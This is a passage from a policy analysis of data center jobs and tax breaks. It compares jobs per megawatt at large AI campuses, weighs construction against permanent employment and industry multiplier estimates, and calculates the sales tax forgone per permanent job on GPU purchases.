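Dividing 100 jobs by the whole site's 1,200 MW would therefore be unfair to the developers. Oracle's forecast of 1,000 jobs would bring Abilene to 0.83 jobs per megawatt, close to the senators' ratio. But that forecast works out to 125 people per building, two and a half times Microsoft's typical number, and it isn't clear whom Oracle counted. The total could include several companies' employees, their contractors and the workers at the power plant. Construction should finish in 2027, so nobody can check the forecast yet.

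It is also easy to use the wrong megawatt figure for Abilene. In March 2026 Crusoe, which is building the site, announced a separate 900 MW campus next door for Microsoft, in a release that the investment firm OurCrowd (2026) posted on its blog. The two sites total 2,100 MW, including 1,200 MW at the original site. Dividing Oracle's 1,000 jobs by the combined total would wrongly give less than 0.5 jobs per megawatt. The new campus has only two buildings, at 450 MW each including any power used for cooling, so it may well have fewer jobs per megawatt than the original site.

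### Richland Parish and other large sites

The senators' ratio implies 4,500 jobs at Meta's 4,500 MW campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. When Meta and the state announced the project in December 2024, they promised 500 or more permanent jobs, or at least 0.11 per megawatt. The ratio gives about nine times that minimum.

The comparison is slightly unfair to Meta, because the company has since enlarged the project and may hire more people. But even 1,500 workers would be only a third of the number the ratio implies. Meta's job numbers elsewhere also rise slowly with the size of the investment. Its data center in Sarpy County, Nebraska, where work began in 2017, has created more than 300 operations jobs on more than $2.5 billion of investment, according to a caption in *Data Centers And Local Labor Markets*, by Bahar and Wright. Skinner reported that Meta expects just over 300 jobs in El Paso,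 Texas, where it is investing $10 billion.

Microsoft has been vaguer about its planned 2,000 MW campus in Pecos, Texas. A spokesperson told Skinner to expect "hundreds of long-term operational roles", which works out to somewhere between about 0.1 and 0.5 jobs per megawatt.

The problem also affects companies that lease data center space to other firms. One of them, CyrusOne, won approval in April 2026 for a site in Sangamon County, Illinois, that will need up to 634 MW when complete, according to Oladimeji (2026) in *CyrusOne Wins Approval for Sangamon, Illinois Data Center*. Sangamon County's *Proposed CyrusOne Data Center* gives a figure of over 100 permanent full-time jobs, or about 0.16 per megawatt. Raju (2026), in *The most well-staffed data center in Illinois?*, reported that a state document sets the minimum at 25.

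Companies have published staff numbers for some older sites, but often without the power figure needed to calculate a ratio of workers to power. *Clouds, Cables, and Megawatts* (Scott, 2026), a policy brief for the Rockefeller Institute of Government, reports that Google's data center in The Dalles, Oregon, which opened in 2006, employs 200 operators in 1.3 million square feet. That is one worker per 6,500 square feet, or somewhat fewer workers for its size than JLARC's typical building.

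The table puts these sites beside the statewide figures for Virginia and Illinois. The ratios for unfinished sites use planned power and promised jobs.

| Site or group of sites | Power (MW) | Permanent jobs promised | Jobs reported later | Jobs per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas (original eight buildings) | about 1,200 | 57 guaranteed; at least 400 expected in 2025; 1,000 expected in 2026 | unfinished | 0.05; 0.33; 0.83 |
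| Meta, Richland Parish, Louisiana | 4,500 | 500 or more | unfinished | 0.11 |
| Microsoft, Pecos, Texas | 2,000 | "hundreds" | unfinished | about 0.1 to 0.5 |
| CyrusOne, Sangamon County, Illinois (leased space) | up to 634 | 25 minimum; over 100 expected | unfinished | 0.04; 0.16 |
| Google, The Dalles, Oregon | unknown | unknown | 200 | unknown |
| Meta, Sarpy County, Nebraska | unknown | unknown | over 300 | unknown |
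| 27 projects in Illinois | unknown | 591 | 534 | unknown |
| All data centers in Virginia | about 5,050 | not applicable | over 8,000 | 1.6 |

The large planned sites all fall below one job per megawatt, and only Oracle's forecast for Abilene comes near it. This strengthens the senators' complaint about permanent jobs, because their ratio overstates the jobs expected at the sites where the tax breaks are likely to be biggest. The ratio is also unsuitable for forecasting employment at a gigawatt campus.

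### Promises and what came of them

Illinois offers the best check on whether promised jobs appear. Companies that take the state's data center tax exemption must create at least 20 full-time jobs. They must also report the number of new jobs every year, according to Illinois DCEO's *2025 Data Centers Annual Report*. By the end of 2024, 27 approved projects had created 534 of a projected 591 permanent jobs, or 90%, according to the University of Illinois' *Data center growth in Illinois spurs debate over energy reliability and affordability*. The companies report these numbers themselves, though a company that misses the legal minimum could lose its tax exemption.

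So the companies have mostly kept these promises, which were small. The 534 jobs come to about 20 per project, almost exactly what the law requires. Capitol News Illinois gives slightly newer totals of 731 committed jobs at 34 data centers, or about 21 each. These data centers are probably more typical than the giant campuses. Some are shared buildings, where the count may leave out tenants' staff.

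A developer has good reason to guarantee few jobs in a contract and forecast more in public. The 100 jobs expected at CyrusOne are four times its contractual minimum. At Abilene, 57 jobs were guaranteed, while officials expected 100 from the first phase. A county can enforce only the guarantee, although the forecast may be more accurate.

### Who is included in the count

Whether contractors are counted makes the largest difference to the number of jobs per megawatt. JLARC estimates that data centers in Virginia provide over 8,000 full-time jobs, including contractors, or about 1.6 per megawatt. If JLARC is right that contractors fill about half the jobs, the ratio without them would be about 0.8, and a company that reports only its own payroll will report about half as many jobs per megawatt. The senators' ratio is between 0.8 and 1.6 and could be consistent with either way of counting.

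Job counts can also appear to grow when the definition of a worker changes. Advisor Perspectives wrote that Microsoft employed 325 people across all its Texas data centers, according to an April 2024 company report, and expected to have 791 "full-time employees and contractors" there by the end of 2026. If the earlier number left out contractors, much of the increase could come from adding them.

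Companies also often share staff between sites. A specialist in cooling or networks may cover several buildings in a region, and a company could count that person at one site, all of them, or none. Statewide totals avoid double counting but can't be used to judge a single project. Microsoft's fact sheet, for example, lists about 200 workers for all its operating data centers in Illinois. Amazon's promise of 2,000 jobs in Mississippi, which Skinner quoted, covers all its data center operations in the state, so it would be wrong to credit all those jobs to the $25 billion of new investment announced with them.

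Planned capacity can be just as misleading as a promised headcount. A site may open one building at a time over several years but need a full set of guards and managers from the first, so its ratio of staff to capacity will start high and fall as the site fills up. A project's tenant can also change. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* (2026), based partly on satellite images and regulatory filings, describes how an extension planned for OpenAI and Oracle became Microsoft's campus. Epoch AI projects 672 MW of power for the computers there in late 2027, while Crusoe gives 900 MW for the site. With the same staff, using 672 MW would make the ratio a third higher.

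### Counts for whole states and the country

JLARC's estimate of 8,000 jobs is the strongest independent number, because JLARC could use employment data from companies that claim Virginia's tax exemption, which about 90% of the industry claims. The ratio of 1.6 jobs per MW divides jobs in fiscal year 2023 by a forecast of peak demand in 2024 (5,050 MW). Since the industry was growing quickly, the true ratio for a single year may be a bit higher. The ratio would be lower if it were based on the full capacity of the buildings, which can be larger than peak demand.

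The statewide estimate also casts doubt on the figure of 50 workers per building. Virginia had about 340 data center buildings, so 8,000 jobs average about 24 per building. Some of the difference arises because the average building has about 185,000 square feet and some of the 340 opened after the job count. The rest suggests that the industry representatives described a building with more workers than average.

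Industry groups have published much higher numbers. Scott cites a Northern Virginia Technology Council count of 17,900 direct operational jobs in Virginia in 2023, more than twice JLARC's estimate for about the same period. Nature Forward's *Data Centers are said to create jobs, but people need to know* quotes an August 2025 study for the Maryland Tech Council, which concluded that an 800,000-square-foot data center "will support nearly 500 permanent jobs". At JLARC's ratio of one worker per 5,000 square feet, a data center that size would have 160 workers.

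The word "support" may explain much of the gap in Maryland, if the 500 include people who work for suppliers or in local shops. The same confusion affects JLARC's results. GMU CARE's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2026), from a research center at George Mason University, cites JLARC for a figure of 15,000 ongoing operations jobs in the state. That is nearly double JLARC's estimate of how many people work at the sites, and the difference is probably jobs elsewhere in the economy. Scioto Analysis' *Data Center Policy in Ohio* (2026) gives an estimate of about 96,000 new jobs in Ohio since 2013, but that is a modelled effect on total employment and can't be compared with a headcount.

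The federal figure is the least useful for estimating how many people work at a data center. Scott reports a Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate of over 500,000 data center employees in 2023, up more than 60% since 2016. With about 25,000 MW of capacity in the country, that would be 20 workers per megawatt, or 2,000 at a 100 MW site, which is more than even the companies claim. The federal industry category also covers web hosting and data processing firms, many of whose employees work in ordinary offices. It can also leave out people who work at data centers, such as guards employed by security contractors, who are counted in a different industry.

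The locations of the workers in the federal count point to the same problem. California, Texas, Florida, New York and Georgia have 40% of them. Virginia isn't among the five, although Scott's table shows it has more data centers than any other state.

Applying Virginia's ratio of 1.6 jobs per megawatt to 25,000 MW gives a rough national total of 40,000 workers. Food & Water Watch's *New Research Debunks Data Center Industry Job Claims* (2026) also bases its estimate on Virginia but arrives at 23,000, so it must have started from fewer workers or more megawatts than JLARC did. Virginia may not be typical, but both totals are less than a tenth of the federal figure.

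### Warehouses and factories

A data center looks much like a warehouse from outside but has far fewer workers. JLARC compared its figure of one worker per 5,000 square feet of data center with one per 650 square feet at some distribution centers. At those rates, a 250,000-square-foot building would have 50 workers as a data center and about 385 as a distribution center. Brookings reports that critics consider data centers among the least labor-intensive structures in the economy.

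Higher pay at the data center doesn't make up for its smaller workforce. If the 50 data center workers earn $100,000 each, which is JLARC's average for Virginia, their combined pay is $5 million a year. Split among 385 warehouse workers, that would be about $13,000 each, much less than a full-time warehouse job pays. But JLARC chose only "some" distribution centers, presumably busy ones. A warehouse with more robots or slower-moving goods would have fewer workers.

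Data centers compare even worse on investment per job. Amazon plans to spend $18 billion on three campuses in northwest Louisiana with 750 full-time positions, or $24 million per job, according to Skinner's figures. Meta's El Paso site works out to about $33 million per job. In Illinois, an investment of $10.7 billion and 731 jobs works out to about $15 million per job. A factory can create a job for a small fraction of these amounts.

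Most of the money invested in a data center never reaches the local economy, so it is a poor measure of what the community gave up. JLARC found that 68% of data center investment in Virginia went to computing and mechanical equipment, mostly bought from companies outside the state. When chips become more expensive, investment per job rises even if nothing changes for the workers or the town.

Investment totals don't always include the same things, either. CyrusOne's $500 million total for its Sangamon County project almost certainly leaves out the computers that its tenants will bring, and perhaps some of the construction. It comes to less than $1 million per megawatt, while Epoch AI puts the cost of Microsoft's Abilene campus at about $38 million per megawatt of computing power. These omissions would help explain why the CyrusOne project's investment per job is only $5 million.

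Warehouses and most factories provide more jobs per megawatt than data centers because they use so little electricity. This comparison matters where power is scarce and a data center might take the supply that a manufacturer needs, but it is little help in judging whether a project is worthwhile where power is plentiful.

All these comparisons also assume that another employer wants the site. CyrusOne plans to build on farmland, and Google's Alabama data center occupies the site of a former coal plant. In places like these, the realistic alternative may be a field or an empty lot. The comparisons also leave out taxes, which the companies cite as the main local benefit.

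### Pay

JLARC's average of about $100,000 a year covers both direct employees and contractors. Pay varies by part of the state and by role, with electrical engineers earning more than guards. The average is the best figure available, but Northern Virginia is an expensive place with many technology employers, and jobs at a rural site in Louisiana or Texas may well pay less.

Illinois has a lower requirement, set by county. Permanent jobs must pay at least 120% of the average county wage, according to the University of Illinois. In the Maryland study, the roughly 500 jobs pay a total of "upwards of $31 million" a year, or about $62,000 each. The lower average is another sign that the study counted people outside the data center.

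## Construction jobs and jobs elsewhere in the economy

The senators count the people who work at a data center once it is running. The companies also count the people who build it, the firms that supply it, and the shops and restaurants where these workers spend their pay. Construction deserves more weight than the senators give it, although some of the work goes to people who live elsewhere. The industry's national total, now 5.5 million jobs, is of little use for judging a site because it does not account for what would have happened without data centers.

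### Peak crews and job-years

Companies often describe a construction workforce by its peak, the largest number of people on site at once. The peak may last only a few months, since the concrete crews can be gone before most of the electricians arrive. Job-years are a fairer measure because each one equals one person employed full-time for a year, so temporary and permanent work can be compared.

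According to Scott, a typical data center employs 1,500 workers during construction. If all of them stayed for 18 months, they would do 1,500 × 1.5 = 2,250 job-years of work. The 100 permanent workers at a finished site would take 22.5 years to do as much.

That calculation overstates the construction work if 1,500 is the peak number of workers. If the crew grows steadily to 1,500 and then shrinks steadily to nothing, it averages 750 workers. The total is then 1,125 job-years, which the permanent staff would match in a little over 11 years. WYSU's *Study* (2025), a public radio story about Ohio, gave a range of a year and a half to three years for building a data center. Three years of construction would double both this total and the earlier one.

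The companies are right that construction is a large part of the work a site provides, perhaps half of it over two decades. Scott cites studies with ratios of 12 to 30 construction jobs per permanent job, but these ratios compare numbers of people, and permanent workers stay much longer. In the example, there are 15 construction workers for each permanent worker, but over 20 years the construction workers do 2,250 job-years of work and the permanent staff do 2,000.

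The senators are right that construction jobs are short-lived, and a town can't plan its schools or housing around 1,500 incomes that disappear after 18 months. The Ohio Consumers' Counsel (2026), the state's official advocate for utility customers, called construction jobs "meaningful and valuable" but wanted policymakers to ask what remains when they end. The result was fairly good at Meta's site in Sarpy County, Nebraska, where more than 1,300 people worked at the peak of construction and more than 300 now have operations jobs, according to the caption in Bahar and Wright. Even if all 1,300 had worked for three years, 300 permanent employees would match their total years of work in 13 years.

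### Who gets the building work

Reliable figures on how many construction workers come from outside the host county are hard to find. The AI Now Institute points out that nothing guarantees the jobs to local people, and cites New York Times reporting on electricians who travel the country from project to project. A traveling electrician rents a room and buys meals in the county but probably sends much of the pay home.

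In some places, though, a local project would bring workers back. WOUB, a public broadcaster in southeast Ohio, reported that tradespeople there often have to leave the region for work. A painters' union official told the station that members were looking forward to the data centers proposed nearby.

The distinction between temporary and permanent work is also less clear where a region builds one site after another. If a 1,500-person crew finishes a site every 18 months and moves straight to the next, the region has 1,500 steady construction jobs. After 15 years it also has ten sites with 1,000 permanent workers. But it had to find land and power for all ten, and it loses the 1,500 construction jobs when it stops building.

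Northern Virginia is the best American example. Scott reports that data centers account for 22% of construction jobs there and 10% in the state as a whole. The Northern Virginia Technology Council counted about 36,700 data center construction jobs in the state in 2023, or two for every operations job, even though its count of operations jobs is high. After so many years of building, a Virginia electrician could reasonably regard data centers as a career. This reliance on data centers also exposes the region's builders to a slowdown.

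Some of these workers would have had jobs anyway. At an event on rural data centers, Brookings panelists found it difficult to separate the jobs that data centers create from the movement of workers within sectors such as construction. When an electrician leaves a hospital project for a data center, the region gains no job, and the hospital may open late.

### How a model turns spending into jobs

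Jobs elsewhere in the economy are much harder to count than jobs on a site, so consultants estimate them with an input-output model, which is built on a table of what each industry buys from every other industry. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers*, a 2026 paper, explains that two common versions, IMPLAN and JEDI, estimate gross effects.

A hypothetical data center pays its 100 workers $100,000 each and spends $8 million a year with local suppliers.

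1. The 100 workers are the direct jobs.
2. If suppliers have one worker for every $200,000 of sales, the $8 million supports 40 jobs. The suppliers spend 20 cents of each dollar of sales with other local firms, which supports another 8 jobs, then 1.6, and so on. The total is 50 indirect jobs.
3. The data center's workers earn $10 million. The 50 supplier workers earn $60,000 each, or $3 million. If households spend half of this $13 million locally, and shops and restaurants have one worker for every $130,000 of sales, their spending supports 50 induced jobs.

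The total is 200 jobs. The Type I multiplier, which is the ratio of direct and indirect jobs to direct jobs alone, is 1.5. The Type II multiplier, which also counts induced jobs, is 2.

The result depends heavily on how much of the money stays in the area. If the data center bought only $4 million of supplies locally, the indirect jobs would fall to 25, the induced jobs to about 44, and the multiplier to about 1.7. This matters for data centers because their most expensive purchases, the computers, usually come from far away.

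A more basic problem is that the model counts every job as an addition to total employment. Hicks explains in *Data Centers and Local Job Creation* that this assumes an unlimited supply of labor, so that nobody leaves another local employer to fill a vacancy. That assumption may be tolerable in a county with high unemployment, but it is a poor one where contractors are already short of electricians.

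Job estimates from economic models can be many times a site's headcount. *Data Centers* (2026), a paper that defends the industry in Brazil, cites a study of a 100 MW AI data center by the consulting firm FGV Projetos. Scala Data Centers and Norgás commissioned the study. FGV Projetos estimated about 12,560 direct and indirect jobs during construction and 1,860 permanent jobs. The senators' figure for a site of the same size is 100 permanent jobs. The two permanent figures are compatible because the Brazilian one comes from an input-output model and the senators' one is a rough count of people at the site.

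### The industry's 5.5 million jobs

The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade association, paid the accounting and consulting firm PwC for the best-known American estimate. The 4.7 million jobs that Digital Realty cited to the senators match PwC's total for 2023. The newest edition, *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2026), puts the 2024 total at about 5.5 million jobs, of which about 1 million are direct and the other 4.5 million are indirect or induced.

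PwC's study counts some jobs outside data centers as direct jobs. It includes everyone in the broad federal industry category that covers data centers, including office workers. The new edition adds parts of neighboring IT industries where firms provide similar services. It also counts part-time and self-employed workers. The previous edition counted about 600,000 direct jobs for 2023, and the wider definition raises that year's figure to just over 1 million. If data centers nationwide had as many workers per megawatt as Virginia's do, only about 40,000 people would work at them.

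The state figures have the same flaw as the federal job count. PwC credits Florida with about 400,000 jobs and Virginia with about 201,000, although Virginia has more than five times as many data centers by Scott's count.

PwC classes construction as part of the indirect and induced effect of capital spending, which accounts for 1.7 million of the 5.5 million jobs. Capital spending also accounts for 611,000 of the about 781,000 jobs added between 2023 and 2024, while only 300 of the added jobs were direct. Many of the added jobs will last only as long as companies keep building and buying equipment at the same pace.

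The study doesn't estimate what would have happened without the industry's spending. In effect, it compares the economy with one in which that spending vanishes and nothing replaces it. PwC describes the jobs as "supported", not newly created, and warns that its model leaves out price changes and shortages of labor or materials. The total also excludes any jobs that customers create by using data centers, so it could have been higher. The number is a reasonable description of how many jobs are connected to the industry's spending. It is misleading when a company presents it as the number of jobs the country would lose without data centers, or as a guide to what one county will gain.

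Ohio shows how much the totals depend on method.

| Estimate for Ohio | Period | Jobs | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, direct | 2024 | 24,120 | the industry, broadly defined |
| PwC, total within the state | 2024 | 106,000 | direct jobs, suppliers, construction and workers' spending |
| PwC, total with other states' effects | 2024 | 153,850 | the above, plus jobs in Ohio that depend on data centers elsewhere |
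| Ohio Chamber of Commerce, 2025 report | unknown | 95,000 | construction, operations and supply chain |
| Ohio Chamber of Commerce's research foundation, 2026 report | 2025 | 69,500 | jobs "supported" |
| Scioto Analysis | 2013–2026 | 96,000 | new jobs |

The chamber's newer figure, from The Times Leader's *New data center report draws questions of accuracy, independence* (2026), is more than a quarter below its earlier one, although the industry was growing. A change of method is the most likely explanation. The Scioto Analysis figure and the chamber's 95,000 measure different things, so neither confirms the other, even though they look close.

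### Comparing places with and without data centers

A better approach is to compare places that got a data center with similar places that didn't. Similar places are hard to find because companies choose counties with good power supply, fiber lines and growing economies, and those counties would probably have added jobs anyway. Several research teams have tried to solve this problem, and their estimates range from no measurable effect to several thousand jobs in a county.

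Hicks used quarterly data from 2000 to 2024 for the 254 counties of Texas to compare employment before and after each data center with the trend in counties that had none. He found no measurable net job gain in the information sector, which includes data centers. His estimate for data processing alone was 153 jobs, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Nationally, data processing has gained about 256,000 jobs since 2010, while wired telecommunications has lost 294,000. Hicks suspects that many of the same people are doing similar work under a new industry code, so some of the apparent growth may only be reclassification.

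Hicks found about 195 additional jobs in non-residential building for each data center. That is far below 1,500, but it leaves out most electricians and pipefitters, who work for specialist contractors with a different industry code. It also leaves out jobs at firms based in other counties. Hicks calls the results preliminary, and they cover one state and two sectors.

The largest recent estimates of local gains come from studies of whole-county employment. Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, compared counties before and after their first data center with similar counties that had none. Employment rose by about 0.9% in the first three years and about 3.5% in the longer term. Wages rose by 1.1% and about 5% over the same periods. The job gain was about 4.1% in metropolitan counties and negligible in less populous ones. Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who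 Benefits?* attributes the difference to rural sites' small permanent staffs, often fewer than 100, and to their use of specialized services from outside the county, though it mentions a small fall in rural unemployment.

The metropolitan result is harder to believe than the rural one. In a county with 100,000 jobs, a 3.5% gain is 3,500 jobs. If the first data center has 100 workers, each would have to bring 34 other jobs, but even PwC's model gives only 4.5. Later data centers may explain part of the gain, since Yue and Zeng found larger effects where several followed within five years. The rest may be growth that would have happened without any data centers.

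Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026) make a similar criticism in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI* and try to avoid the problem. They predict where data centers would grow using two older facts about some 3,130 counties: how close each is to a long-distance fiber hub, and its share of the country's urban college population in 1980. The prediction also uses the growth of data center revenue abroad, which no American county controls. They then estimate the effect on jobs from the predicted growth alone.

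They found that from 1995 to 2020, a roughly 2.7-fold increase in a county's cumulative data center revenue raised employment by 3.9%. Total wages on residents' tax returns rose by 5.9%, but there was no clear increase in local employers' payrolls. The effect on construction employment was about eight times as large over the first ten years as over the full 25, which fits a burst of building that fades. A later version by Alvarez and colleagues has the same pattern.

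The method is clever, but counties with many college graduates in 1980 probably grew for reasons unrelated to data centers. Two checks also raise doubts. When the researchers considered only whether a county had ever had a data center, they estimated an employment gain of about 17.5%, which is very hard to believe. When they compared counties only with others in the same state, the main employment effect fell to 2.6% and was no longer statistically significant, and the construction effect almost disappeared.

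Research on these job effects is still unsettled. The May 2026 version of Bahar and Wright's paper covered 93 counties that received a first large data center between 2008 and 2024. It compared each county with a weighted mix of counties that had followed the same employment path beforehand. Relative to that mix, private employment rose by 4 to 5%, or about 4,400 jobs in the median county, and wages rose by about 3%.

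Brookings has since doubled the sample to about 1,500 facilities, and its comparison group is now places where a company announced a data center and then canceled it. It now estimates a gain of roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical county, which is close to the number of people a site employs, and no longer finds a wage gain. The old and new job figures may not be fully comparable, because the first covers all private employment and the second seems to come from data processing and telecommunications.

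Canceled projects are probably the best comparison so far, because companies had judged those places suitable too. But there are only 52 of them, and places where projects failed because of weak power supply or local opposition may differ from places where data centers were built. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all donate to Brookings, but any influence from them would probably have made the number larger, not smaller.

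None of this research settles the question for the AI campuses now under construction, because the data end in 2020 or 2024, when most sites were far smaller. The evidence suggests modest gains at best for rural counties, where many of the new campuses are going, and doesn't support applying a national multiplier to them.

### What Ohio's estimate depends on

An October 2026 cost-benefit study by Scioto Analysis, a policy research firm, estimated that data centers brought Ohio $77 billion in benefits between 2013 and 2026, against $15 billion in costs. Additional wages, from about 96,000 new jobs and higher earnings, made up $75 billion of the benefits. The study discusses construction but doesn't give it a separate dollar value, so building work seems to count only through employment and wages.

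The study's case for data centers therefore depends almost entirely on the job estimate. Wages are also a generous measure of benefit, because someone who leaves a $60,000 job for an $80,000 one gains only $20,000. If nobody fills the old job, total wages in the state also rise by only $20,000.

Using the revised Brookings estimate would reduce total benefits to roughly the level of the costs. If each of Ohio's 88 counties had gained 200 jobs, the total would be 17,600, and reducing the $75 billion in proportion would leave about $14 billion. This is only a rough check. The Columbus area has a large cluster of sites and has surely gained more than a typical county, but most Ohio counties have probably gained fewer than 200 jobs, and many have no large data center.

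Scioto Analysis says its results "depend heavily" on its employment assumptions. It expects much less from future projects because it assumes that counties get most of their job gains from their first data center. Yue and Zeng's finding about clusters suggests the opposite. For 2027 to 2034, Scioto Analysis forecasts that benefits under current policy will be only about 4% above costs. A ban on new construction does slightly better in its model because Ohio would keep most of the jobs it already has and avoid some of the increase in electricity prices. When the firm varied its main assumptions 10,000 times, the median result for current policy was a net loss of $6.7 billion.

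## What the tax exemptions on GPUs cost and what they buy

Ohio expected its sales tax exemption for data centers to cost $136 million in fiscal 2025, but it cost nearly $1.6 billion, according to Levy (2026), in *Ohio calls time on data-center tax break after cost balloons*. Texas and Virginia each give up more than $1 billion a year. Virginia gives up about $207,000 a year for every job at the exempt sites, roughly twice what the average data center worker earns.

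The states' real loss depends on how many data centers would have come without the exemption. Virginia's officials assume that 90% of the investment would have gone elsewhere, and at that rate the exemption pays for itself. A newer study of Georgia puts the share at 30%. If that were true of Virginia, the state and its counties would be losing billions.

### How the exemption works

Most states charge sales tax on computers, and a matching use tax when a company buys them elsewhere and brings them in. A data center exemption removes both taxes for companies that promise a certain amount of investment and number of jobs. Once a state agency has approved the project, suppliers leave the tax off their invoices. Because the state pays nothing out, legislators don't vote on an amount each year, and the cost can grow without anyone deciding to increase it.

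The table gives the main terms in three states. The Texas terms come mostly from Route Fifty's *Texas is giving data centers more than $1 billion in tax breaks* (2026), and the Georgia terms from *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (Justice and Shepherd, 2025), a study for the state's auditors. The Virginia terms are the standard ones in state law, but the law sets easier terms in poorer areas.

| State and type of site | Minimum investment | Minimum jobs | Minimum pay | Duration |
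|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, over 100,000 square feet | $200 million | 20 | 120% of county average | up to 15 years |
| Texas, over 250,000 square feet | $500 million | 40 | 120% of county average | up to 20 years |
| Virginia | $150 million | 50 | 150% of local average | to 2035, later for the largest investors |
| Georgia, counties over 50,000 people | $250 million | 25 | 110% of county average | to 2033 |
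| Georgia, counties under 30,000 people | $25 million | 5 | 110% of county average | to 2033 |

Virginia requires less investment than Texas but more jobs and higher pay. Texas also requires each job to be full-time and to exist for at least five years, as the Texas Comptroller (2023) explained in a letter. The larger Texas projects must also contract for 20 MW of transmission capacity.

These minimums suit the smaller data centers that legislators had in mind when they wrote the laws, and they don't rise with the size of the project. In Texas, a $35 billion campus needs the same 40 jobs as a $500 million project, although its tax saving may be 70 times as large.

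Texas also has little information on whether companies meet the minimums. The comptroller's office had audited only 20 of the 138 qualified data centers by July 2026 and found six in breach of their terms, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. At least four of the six had not created the required jobs. That is a high failure rate for such low minimums, but the auditors may not have picked the 20 at random, so the 30% breach rate may not apply to all the sites.

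### New chips renew the benefit

Virginia exempts servers, routers and similar hardware from sales and use tax, as well as the chillers and backup generators that keep them running, according to the Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (2026). Tenants in shared buildings can also use the exemption. Software sold separately and general building work remain taxable. Ohio's exemption is broader and includes construction materials.

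Virginia's exemption also applies to equipment that upgrades or replaces the original purchase, which makes it much more valuable. State officials assume that companies replace their equipment about every five years, though they note that more are waiting longer. On a five-year cycle, a company with a 20-year exemption can buy four sets of computers without paying sales tax. By contrast, a factory that gets a tax break on a machine may not need to replace it for decades.

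The annual cost of a data center depends heavily on how long its chips last. Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a site with 1,000 MW of computing power costs about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasts three years, and $7 billion if it lasts seven. Its model includes no sales tax, on the grounds that most states exempt data center equipment.

### Property tax abatements and federal deductions

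Companies can combine the sales tax exemption with other tax breaks, including local property tax abatements. Signal Ohio reported that local governments in Ohio usually take 75% off a data center's property tax for 15 to 30 years, and that the state exempts large sites from its 5.75% sales tax. An industry-backed study estimated that state and local tax breaks in Ohio, including job creation credits, were worth a total of $2.5 billion from 2017 to 2024.

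The senators think the sales tax exemption may be the most valuable of these. That is plausible, but it depends on local taxes. Virginia's counties tax computers every year, and the state estimates that local governments will collect about $2.1 billion over five years from the investments companies made in fiscal 2025. The sales tax exemption saved the companies $1.9 billion on the same investments. A county that waived all its taxes on a site could therefore give up about as much as the sales tax exemption costs.

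The other tax break is federal. Under the 2025 tax law, a company can deduct the full cost of equipment from its taxable income in the first year of use, which is called full expensing. This mainly changes when the company pays its taxes. At the 21% federal rate, deducting $100 of GPUs at once reduces that year's tax by $21. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years would also save $21, but later. At 8% interest, getting the whole saving in the first year is worth about $2.90 more than spreading it out.

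A 6% sales tax exemption on the same $100 of GPUs saves the company $6, or $4.74 after federal tax, because the company could have deducted the sales tax. So the state exemption is probably worth more than full expensing for GPUs. The federal deduction is the same in every state, so it can't affect which state a company chooses, though it may affect how much the company builds.

Senate Democrats asked in September about savings under the 2025 law. A company's answer will depend on whether it counts the full deduction or only the gain from taking it early. The Tax Foundation opposes the proposals by Senators Warner and Wyden, which would limit full expensing but wouldn't change state sales taxes.

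### Where the 39% comes from

The senators' estimate that GPUs make up about 39% of the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data center almost certainly comes from Bernstein, an investment research firm. Bernstein's analysis, which Investing.com reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), gives the same percentage for a site of the same size. It puts the total cost at around $35 billion, or $35 million per megawatt, so the GPUs would cost about $13.65 billion.

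Bernstein's analysts used industry discussions and outside data, not a survey of actual sites, to estimate the cost of a site filled with one product, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack. Each rack costs about $5.9 million, made up of $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for its share of the physical infrastructure. A site that used custom chips, as some of Google's do, would cost about 19% less. Nvidia estimated a much higher cost per gigawatt than Bernstein did, $50 billion to $60 billion, which Bernstein thought might reflect more expensive future chips.

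The analysis also puts Nvidia's gross profit at about 29% of all spending on an AI data center. Much of the spending that a sales tax would cover is therefore Nvidia's markup. If competition lowered GPU prices, states would forgo less revenue on the same number of chips.

The 39% figure is probably too low for a tax estimate, because states exempt more than GPUs. All the computing hardware in Bernstein's rack makes up 58% of the cost. In Virginia, exempt purchases were 68% of participating companies' total investment in fiscal 2025.

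### Forgone sales tax per permanent job

The 39% figure can be combined with a tax rate and the senators' ratio of jobs to megawatts. The cost per megawatt times the GPU share is the amount spent on GPUs for each megawatt. Multiplying that by the tax rate gives the forgone tax per megawatt, and dividing by the number of jobs per megawatt gives the forgone tax per job:

Forgone sales tax per permanent job = (cost per MW × GPU share × tax rate) ÷ jobs per MW

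With Bernstein's cost, a 6% tax and one permanent job per megawatt, the tax saving on the first set of GPUs is ($35 million × 0.39 × 0.06) ÷ 1 = $819,000 per job. A 100 MW site would have 100 permanent workers and a tax saving of $81.9 million.

A site may already cost more than Bernstein's figure. According to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, Foxconn, which builds servers for Nvidia, expects sites with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips to cost up to $47 billion per gigawatt. At that cost, the forgone tax rises to $1.1 million per job if GPUs are still 39% of the total. The table shows how the result changes with the other assumptions, using a 6% tax throughout.

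| Assumption | Cost per MW | Exempt share | Jobs per MW | Forgone tax per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein's cost | $35 million | 39% | 1 | $819,000 |
| Foxconn's cost | $47 million | 39% | 1 | $1.10 million |
| Nvidia's highest cost | $60 million | 39% | 1 | $1.40 million |
| All computing hardware exempt | $35 million | 58% | 1 | $1.22 million |
| Virginia's jobs per megawatt | $35 million | 39% | 1.6 | $512,000 |
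| Meta's minimum promise in Richland Parish | $35 million | 39% | 0.11 | $7.4 million |

The number of jobs affects the result most, because it varies far more between sites than the price of the hardware does. The largest campuses tend to have the fewest jobs per megawatt. A modest difference in tax rates hardly changes the result. At Ohio's state rate of 5.75%, the figure in the first row would fall only to about $785,000.

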